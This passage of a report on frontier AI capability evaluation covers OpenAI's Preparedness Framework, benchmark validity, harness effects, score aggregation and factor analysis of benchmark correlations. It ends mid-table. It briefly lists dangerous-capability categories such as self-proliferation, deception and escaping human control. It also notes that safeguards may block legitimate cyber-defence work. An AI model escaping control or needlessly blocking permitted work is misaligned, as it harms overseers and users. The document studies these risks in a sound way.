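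OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and recommends what to do, and top management decides. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, then released the model on 3 September after judging its new safeguards sufficient, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and universal monitoring among its responses to the rating. The release therefore depended on both the rating and OpenAI's view of these safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later described safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had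 held back.

The consequences of a rating have changed over time. Under the 2023 beta version of the framework, OpenAI could release only models that it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It now allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. In 2025 it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its operations, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments. The thresholds therefore mark where OpenAI's obligations change, and a model can cross one without a sudden leap in ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these rules may soon change again.

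### How well benchmark makers justify their tests

A rating can be no more reliable than the proxy tasks behind it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how the makers of language model benchmarks justify them. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers recorded how its authors defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

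Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and the standard was fairly low. Papers could meet it by using real-world tasks or by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which is the most relevant evidence for grouping benchmarks under a label. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers cannot easily tell whether a two-point gap between models is due to chance.

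Most of the reviewed papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases the target was a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which might include recognising what a user wants and producing output in a set format. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers academic benchmarks, so companies' private tests of dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

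Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately if it has any
- measure nothing else, such as skill at following a strict answer format
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of interest
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination, meaning that test material may have been in the training data
- use statistical methods to compare models
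- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Their example of unrepresentative tasks is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good AIME score would not predict how a language model handles larger numbers.

OpenAI's second set of exploit tasks follows the advice on contamination, but it has only 20 flaws. If these were a random sample of similar flaws, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The flaws also all come from a single browser engine, so the set leaves out most of what "cyber offence" covers.

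### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which includes the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, reports two results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model has in view.

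Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe this kind of effect with an equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score on question i and θᵢ is the model's ability on it. The next three terms are the effects of the question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context, and εᵢ is random noise. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people, includes only ability and noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many questions, but a poor harness can lower the score on all of them. Adding more questions would then make the estimate more precise but still too low.

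*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the tools, settings and computing budget in the description of what evaluators tested. It would be clearer to say that Astra scored 99.9% with a certain harness than to attribute the score to Astra alone.

The better figure depends on the prediction being made. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the result to compare with other models, since they can all use the standard harness. The 99.9% is more useful for predicting what Astra could do when used by skilled people. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a single suitable set of conditions is enough for a model to have a capability.

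OpenAI takes this second view of dangerous capabilities. Its framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools and the strongest settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But that result may not predict well what an ordinary user will get. The cyber results in *Path to Astra*, for example, come from a configuration for approved cyber defenders, and the default version refuses many of the same requests.

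### Ways of combining results

Evaluators have to combine several scores into one verdict. The simplest method is to take the mean, which, as Jo and Wilson observe, implicitly treats every question as equally informative about ability. A weighted mean gives more weight to the tests evaluators consider important. Statistical models such as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index use the scores themselves to estimate how much each test should count. Under a threshold rule, an AI model may earn a rating with one high score, or it may need to pass every test. Experts can also look at all the results and decide case by case.

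The choice can change which of two models appears more dangerous. In this invented example, two models take four cyber subtests, each scored as a percentage.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 90 | 50 |
| Writing exploits | 80 | 50 |
| Moving through a network | 30 | 60 |
| Avoiding detection | 20 | 50 |
| Mean with equal weights | 55 | 52.5 |
| Mean with weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% | 49 | 53 |

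With equal weights, model A ranks ahead. An evaluator who thinks the last two skills matter somewhat more would rank B ahead, although neither model has changed. If the first two subtests have the same weight as each other, and so do the last two, A leads only if the first two together have more than about 46% of the total weight.

The choice of threshold rule changes the ratings just as much. Only A is rated High if a score of 75 on any subtest is enough, while only B is if a model needs at least 45 on all four. Jo and Wilson describe a similar choice in educational testing, where a question may require all of several skills or any one of them.

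The right rule depends on how attacks work. Suppose an attack needs all four steps, and the scores are independent probabilities of completing each one. Model A would then succeed in about 4% of its attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2), and B in 7.5%. But if a criminal group already has people who can move through networks unseen and lacks only new exploits, A would be more useful to it. A single cyber score can't predict the outcome in both cases.

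If A were better on all four subtests, these weights would not matter, because any mean with positive weights would put A first. More generally, the more closely the subtests correlate, the less the weights affect the ranking. Evaluators can weight the tests in a reflective category in many reasonable ways and get much the same order of models. In a formative category, the weights are part of the definition, so evaluators need to justify them by how they intend to use the score.

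Expert judgement can take account of details that a formula leaves out, such as whether an attacker using a brilliant exploit would be caught at once. OpenAI relies on it heavily. If every automated score is below its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is neither High nor Critical, but it can also ask for deeper tests, and it bases its final view on all the available evidence. But outsiders can't apply the same rule to a new model and check the answer. If experts decide how much each test counts only after seeing the results, almost any pattern of scores could support the rating.

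### Why categories join or leave the lists

The developers' lists build on an earlier one in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, where Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) named nine dangerous capabilities: cyber offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). They chose abilities that could lead to extreme harm if someone misused the model or if the model itself pursued harmful aims.

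Later lists are shorter. The table below compares the nine with those in OpenAI's framework, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law.

| Area | Shevlane and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
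|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons acquisition | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological only under study | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | Removed in 2025 | No separate threshold | Added in 2025 | Yes |
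| AI research | AI development | AI self-improvement | Automated research in key fields | Yes | Part of loss of control |
| Escaping human control | Deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation | Only under study | Sabotage by systems that people rely on | Exploratory | Loss of control |

OpenAI gives the clearest reasons for its choices. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm. None of these criteria requires that a model that does well on one test in a category also do well on the others.

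Test performance played a small part in OpenAI's 2025 decision to split the "model autonomy" category of its earlier framework into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to survive and replicate. The company's main reason was that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration of AI progress. It added that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for long-range autonomy. But different tests can still rank models in the same order, and OpenAI cites no scores to show that a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another.

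OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the categories under study largely for two reasons. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully test models on it, and would-be bomb makers also face physical obstacles such as getting fissile material. Neither reason implies that skill in nuclear physics is unrelated to skill in chemistry.

Persuasion is the clearest example of a category whose inclusion depends on how harm is defined. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 on the grounds that many of its risks need society-wide solutions and that it does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society does not release the company from its own responsibility. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation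 because misuse could cause severe harm.

OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. That document counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm, a far lower threshold than the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company leaves manipulation off one list and includes it on the other because of its legal duties, not because of any finding about how persuasive ability relates to other skills.

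The reasons given for these lists are therefore mostly that the capabilities are expected to cause harm and that testing for that harm is practical. The scores in a category may still have a common cause, but the lists are not evidence of one.

### The defence from precaution

A developer can reply that it needs a rule for when to take precautions, not a scientifically unified category. OpenAI's governance framework is close to this position. Under it, failing some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI has also treated models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. On this view, "cyber offence" can be a mixed category whose members share only a consequence, provided the rule leads to safeguards in time.

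This defence is reasonable, but it still depends on developers being able to predict that a model with low scores on the proxy tasks won't give serious help with the harm in question. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models could enable a severe cyber attack, and that a cautious test flags 9 of them and 30 of the harmless ones. Only 9 of the 39 flagged models, or 23%, are dangerous, so a flag is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. But only 1 of the 61 models that the test clears is dangerous, which is less than 2%, so the test still works well as a precaution.

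If attackers have better tools than the evaluators and can get dangerous help from five of the cleared models, the risk among the cleared models is about 8%, and evaluators could not detect the difference from the scores. The same could happen if a developer trained a new model in a way that improved its performance in real attacks more than on the proxies. A precautionary category therefore needs tests that remain reliable when models are new and attackers are skilled, which are two of the hardest conditions for any prediction. False alarms also matter because they lead to unnecessary safeguards, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

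A general score could also trigger precautions. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based partly on TechCrunch. The proposal relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. If the main dangers all grew with general ability, such a limit could remove much of the need for separate categories. But it could miss a model trained intensively to write exploits if that training did not also improve its prediction of ordinary text.

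## What correlations among benchmark scores show

If categories such as "mathematics" and "cyber offence" are more than labels, tests in the same category should rank models more similarly than tests in different categories. Researchers can check this with existing scores, mainly by using factor analysis. The method dates to 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind the correlations among mental tests. Since 2023, several groups have applied it to language models and found between one and eight underlying abilities.

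### Factor analysis step by step

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose that fifty invented models have taken two mathematics tests and two coding tests, with these results:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
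| Coding 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Tests with the same label correlate slightly more strongly than tests with different labels.

The analyst then rescales the tests to have the same spread and finds the weighted combination that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Here it gives all four tests equal weight. Its size (its eigenvalue) is the sum of any row of the table, 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.2. Each test contributes one unit of variation, so the component accounts for 3.2 of 4 units, or 80%. The next component is the difference between a model's mathematics and coding results. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.4, or 10% of the variation. The differences between tests with the same label make up the last 10%.

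Each test has a correlation of 0.89 with the general component, which here is the same as its loading. The component accounts for 80% of each test's variation, which is the square of the loading.

Principal component analysis covers all the variation in scores, including noise and the quirks of single tests. Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variation that tests share. If a fifth of each test's variation in the example is noise, the shared part is 3.2 units, and the general factor accounts for 3.0 of them. That is 75% of all the variation but 94% of the shared variation, so it matters which figure a study reports. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested models on eight tasks in Danish, from citizenship questions to news summaries. One principal component accounted for 75% of the variation, but the abstract reports that a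 single factor accounts for 95%. The gap could arise if the 95% counts only shared variation.

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, she keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that they account for more variation than a single test does. In the example, this leaves only the general factor. If she keeps adding factors until they cover 85% of the variation, she also keeps the contrast between mathematics and coding. Parallel analysis is stricter. She shuffles each test's scores separately, which destroys any real relation between tests, and repeats this thousands of times to see how large the eigenvalues get by chance. She keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than their chance counterparts, which in the example again leaves only the general factor.

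The number of factors an analyst keeps can therefore differ from the number of categories that could help with prediction. The example contains a real difference between mathematics and coding, but two of the three rules discard it. The result also depends on the number of tests. With ten tests of each kind and the same correlations, the contrast would have an eigenvalue of 1.2, and the Kaiser rule would keep it.

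The same correlations fit more than one description equally well. Instead of a general ability and a small contrast, the analyst could assume separate mathematical and coding abilities that correlate at 0.875. Each test would load at 0.89 on its own ability, and the table would be exactly the same. Analysts call switching between such descriptions rotation.

### Why studies find between one factor and eight

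*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed early models such as GPT-3 and concluded that their capabilities were "not monolithic". *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a public leaderboard and found a strong general factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) aimed to replace average scores with a profile of skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) ran a factor analysis of standard benchmarks before introducing its own tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the general component across successive generations of models.

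| Study | Sample | How the researchers chose the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | Three correlated factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factors proposed in advance from a theory of human intelligence | One general factor (66% of variation) and a narrower one for knowledge and reading |
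| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser rule and 85% of variation | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 models on five benchmarks; 3 to 8 models per period on four | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | One component (90% on five benchmarks); on four, 92%, then 80%, then 64% in successive periods |

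These results conflict less than they seem to. Maimon and colleagues had more than four times as many tests as Haznitrama and colleagues, and they aimed to explain 85% of the variation, which a single factor rarely does. They also assumed the factors were uncorrelated, so anything all the tests share has to appear as loadings on several factors. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, and two of the three correlations were moderate, at 0.43 and 0.51. A general factor could account for these, as it could for the correlation of 0.875 in the example.

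In one of Krakauer's analyses, which used nine models and six benchmarks, the number of components kept depended on the rule. The second component's eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to keep it under the Kaiser rule. But the cut-off from shuffled scores was 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only the first component.

The results also depend on the range of models tested. Burnell and colleagues included some models trained only to predict text and others also trained to follow instructions. Models with this extra training tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which consists mostly of tests of next-word prediction. This difference probably helped separate the two factors. A sample of only instruction-trained models would show less of this difference.

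A general component usually explains less of the variation in scores when the tests are more varied. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers recent benchmarks that include video, computer use and a factory-building game, and its general component explains only about half of the variation. This figure is approximate because Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

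Some of the smaller factors rest on little evidence. No task has a loading above 0.38 in size on Maimon and colleagues' "social and ethical judgement" factor, so the factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in any one task. The eight factors barely changed when the researchers left out any single task, and reappeared when they removed 30% of the models. This is good evidence that the pattern is stable in their data, but it doesn't show that the factors' names are accurate. The researchers had two language models propose the names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings.

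They also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For the 13 models on both lists, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena rating. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86, so sorting the tests into skills did not improve predictions of people's overall preferences. A skill profile could still help someone choose a model for a particular job.

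### The reported decline of the general component

Krakauer argues that the general component was strongest when every developer was building larger models in similar ways, and that it weakened as they began to specialise. In his most striking example, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks falls from 92% to 64%. But the 64% comes from only four models, released from September 2024 on. With so few models, even four unrelated tests would on average give a share of around 60%, so the result can hardly show whether the general factor weakened or disappeared. Krakauer accepts that the two-factor pattern in this last group can't be confirmed statistically.

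The better-supported fall, on five benchmarks, is from 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for seven released between April and September 2024. Parallel analysis keeps one component in each group. Krakauer attributes the fall to differences in how developers built their models, which is plausible, but swapping one or two models in a group of seven could change the result noticeably. Later models also scored closer to the maximum on older benchmarks. When most models score around 90%, small chance differences in score affect their ranking more, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

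Krakauer also removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. The average is not good evidence for that, because after a model's general level is subtracted, its remaining highs and lows must roughly cancel out. With five equally weighted tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

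### Whether tests with the same label belong together

Some pairs of tests stay positively correlated after the general component is removed, and these pairs are useful for checking labels. In Krakauer's data, MATH (competition problems) correlates with GPQA Diamond (very difficult science questions) at 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) correlates with HumanEval (a coding test) at 0.53. Sorting by label would instead have put the two mathematics tests together. One possible reason is that the tests in each pair are similar in difficulty. Strong models get similarly high scores on easy tests and spread out on hard ones, so tests of similar difficulty can end up in the same group whatever their subject.

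Mathematics doesn't get a factor of its own in the other studies either. In the analysis by Maimon and colleagues, GSM8K loads mainly on two factors, specialist knowledge and precision. The Math task also loads on precision, but a task about summarising long texts loads on that factor most strongly. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, the two tests load on the same factor, but it is a broad reasoning factor that also includes abstract pattern puzzles.

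The reasoning factor is also a poor match for the tests labelled as reasoning. HELM, the test collection used in the study, includes the puzzle sets bAbI and Dyck under reasoning. But bAbI loaded only 0.40 on the reasoning factor, slightly less than on comprehension, and Dyck loaded only 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning, in which a model infers a pattern from examples, whereas these two tests are deductive.

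Ilić and Gignac began with four categories from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they could not get an acceptable fit when they grouped the tests this way. They settled on a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, plus one factor that merged subject knowledge with reading and writing. Because they chose the categories before the analysis, the results could have contradicted them, which makes this a fairer test of the labels than naming the factors afterwards.

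For a more direct comparison, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Epoch AI's description of its method gives these two numbers the other way round, probably by mistake. Its summary describes correlations as "nearly as high" across categories as within them, which implies that the within-category median is higher.

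If so, a label helps a little. Results from another coding test would predict how models rank on a new coding test slightly better than results from a mathematics test would. The difference of 0.11 is uncertain because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and because "other" is a category for tests that fit nowhere else. The comparison also doesn't show that a coding average predicts better than a general average. Zhu and Kearns tested forecasts of this kind directly.

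None of the five factor studies reports a separate factor for cyber offence, and Epoch AI's four categories do not include it. These sources therefore provide no evidence on whether tests of finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through networks belong in one category.

### Hazard and safety tests

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated models' safety benchmark results with a general capability score, calculated as the first principal component of their results on ordinary capability benchmarks. Scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, and so did hazardous knowledge on WMDP, a multiple-choice test about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Other safety tests had little relation to the general score. The researchers were mainly concerned that a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

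Their result also matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. If a test of hazardous knowledge ranks models almost exactly as a general score does, it adds little to a forecast. The test is still useful because a general score can't show how much a model knows about dangerous pathogens. A high correlation also depends on developers treating the subject in similar ways, so it would not hold for a model whose developer had removed that material from the training data.

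Factor studies also group some tests with safety-related labels with reasoning tests. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, slightly above the arithmetic test GSM8K. CivilComments, in which models have to identify toxic comments, was close behind. Models in this sample that did well on BBQ also tended to do well at arithmetic, so a good BBQ score may not be a sign of fairness. The researchers suggest that a model has to reason about these questions to avoid the tempting wrong answer.

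This relation may not last. Among the more recent models that Maimon and colleagues tested, TruthfulQA was one of the tasks that added the most information beyond the other tasks. The two studies used different models and partly different versions of the tests, so the reason for the difference is unclear. But a safety test that mostly repeats the general score in one set of models may add information in another.

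### Correlations without a common ability

A large first factor does not imply that models have a single general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent skills can produce one too. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, each test draws on a random 60 of them, and a model's score on a test is the sum of its levels on those 60. A second test will include, on average, 60% of the skills in the first, so the two tests share 36 skills. If each skill contributes one unit of variance, each score has a variance of 60 and the two scores have a covariance of 36, so their correlation is 36/60 = 0.6.

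With six such tests, the first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, or 67% of the variation. This is about what Ilić and Gignac found, yet the invented models have no general ability at all. They have only 100 unrelated skills, which the tests sample in overlapping ways. The broader the tests, the larger the apparent general factor:

| Skills per test (of 100) | Average number shared by two tests | Correlation | First component with six tests |
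|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 42% |
| 60 | 36 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 90 | 81 | 0.9 | 92% |

The skills might include following the required answer format, keeping track of a long text, or recalling a scientific term. Most language benchmarks require several of these at once, so some overlap between benchmarks seems likely.

In Thomson's model, scores still predict results on a new test if it is also broad, but they predict results on narrow tasks much less well. A task that needs only 10 of the 100 skills would share 6 of them with a typical test and correlate with it at 0.24. The total score on all six tests would correlate with the task at only 0.3. If one stage of a cyber attack depends on a few specific skills, a general score could therefore be a poor guide to it, even though it predicts most benchmarks well.

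A category can also be useful in this model. If two cyber tests each use 60 skills and share 50 of them, they correlate at 0.83, compared with 0.6 for an average pair. The "cyber" label would support predictions because of this overlap, although no single "cyber ability" exists. It would not support predictions about a new cyber task that needed different skills.

Correlations can also arise when abilities reinforce each other. Psychologists have suggested that children's abilities become correlated because each helps the others develop. The same could happen during training, since a model that reads well may learn more from programming manuals, and practice with code may help it follow long arguments. Suppose reading and coding start out independent, and each rises by 0.4 points for every point the other rises. They would then have a correlation of 0.69, even though no third ability causes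 both. But improving one would improve the other, at least while the model is still learning.

Krakauer relates this debate to AI by distinguishing a statistical general factor, which summarises the correlations, from a mechanistic one, which causes them. Thomson's model and mutual reinforcement are compatible with a statistical factor but not a mechanistic one. If either explanation is right, the general factor would be closer to a formative measure than a reflective one.

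### Model size and release date

Benchmark scores may correlate because of something other than a shared ability, such as model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the general factors in such studies may largely reflect model size.

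For the leaderboard models, however, size can't be the whole explanation. Parameter count accounted for about 25% of the variation in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. The tests' average loading on that factor was 0.81, so size alone would produce correlations between tests of roughly 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.16, but the average correlation was 0.73. Parameter count is only part of what people mean by scale, though, and the amount and quality of training data could account for much of the rest.

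Release date can inflate correlations in a similar way. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another. Two new models score 80 and 90 on the first test and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the tests rank the models in opposite orders, but across all four models the scores correlate at 0.95. A forecaster can rely on this correlation to predict whether a new model will beat GPT-3, but it would mislead someone choosing between two current models.

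Epoch AI warns about this problem. Its data for one measure, the length of task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date, which alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. He calculated how far each of 19 models scored above or below what was expected for its date, and repeated the analysis with these differences. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. The general component thus seems to partly reflect newer models being better, but most of it remained after the adjustment. However, a straight-line trend may not capture all the effects of time, since progress was faster in some years than in others.

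### Deep and contingent explanations

Developers may also create the correlations on purpose. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything, so developers work on all of the abilities.

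Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models score high on it if they do better than their general level would suggest on office work, computer use and the factory-building game, and worse on video, visual puzzles and very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on multi-step tasks that models carry out on their own, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined all the scores,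 this focus should have raised the mathematics scores too.

The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Parallel analysis put the component on the borderline of what chance could produce. The component also suggests that scores on two tests of computer use may correlate because one developer worked hard on both. That would be a problem for capability categories, because a forecaster who knew only which company made a model might then predict its results about as well as one who had its scores on similar tests.

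The two explanations lead to different forecasts for tasks that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a model with a high general score should do well on them. In the contingent world, its score is evidence only about the kinds of task that developers have chosen to train for. This matters for dangerous capabilities because developers have commercial reasons to improve coding, which is useful for cyber attacks, but hardly any to make models better at helping with biological weapons. A general score might therefore predict cyber ability well in both worlds, but predict ability to help with biological weapons well only in the deep one.

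Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that has not leaked into training data, and checking whether the results follow the general component. But it notes that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. It adds that tests the best models fail attract more attention, so the known examples may be unrepresentative.

The study by Haznitrama and colleagues resembles such a check. They adapted three psychological tests for ten recent models: abstract pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens in boxes and a card-sorting game with changing rules. The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with that average. This second figure is based on at most ten models, so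 the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The puzzles also came from an existing public dataset, so the models may have seen them before.

This kind of check would be much more informative with more models, especially if they were released at about the same time and the researchers had chosen the unusual tasks before seeing any scores. A more direct test would be to train a model on one ability and measure the others, which should hardly change if the correlations are contingent.

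## Predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis

Factor analysis finds patterns in scores that the analyst already has. To be useful for forecasting, those patterns must also hold for scores left out of the analysis, and a close fit to the known scores is only weak evidence that they will.

Researchers usually report accuracy as R², the share of the variation in scores that the forecasts account for. R² is 1 if every forecast is exactly right, and 0 if the forecasts are no better than guessing the average score. An analyst can raise it by adding predictors, even worthless ones. If she uses five columns of random numbers to explain the scores of 21 models on one test, the best-fitting formula will have an R² of about 0.25 on average. With 20 columns, it will fit perfectly. On new models, the same formula would usually do worse than guessing the average, so its R² would be negative.

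The difficulty of a held-out test, in which an analyst hides some scores and then forecasts them, depends on which scores she hides. If she hides scattered scores, she still has other results for the same models and benchmarks. Hiding a whole benchmark tests whether the other benchmarks can predict its scores, and hiding a whole category tests whether benchmarks from other categories can. None of the studies below forecasts scores on a benchmark that no model has taken. Even when researchers leave a benchmark out of their summary scores, they use some models' results on it to learn how it relates to those scores.

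### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one general score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, so they could not simply average each model's results. Instead they placed models and benchmarks on the same scale with the formula

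score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that overlap with both.

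As a reference point, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁶), or about 83%. The table adds two later models and an invented, harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
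|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 8% |
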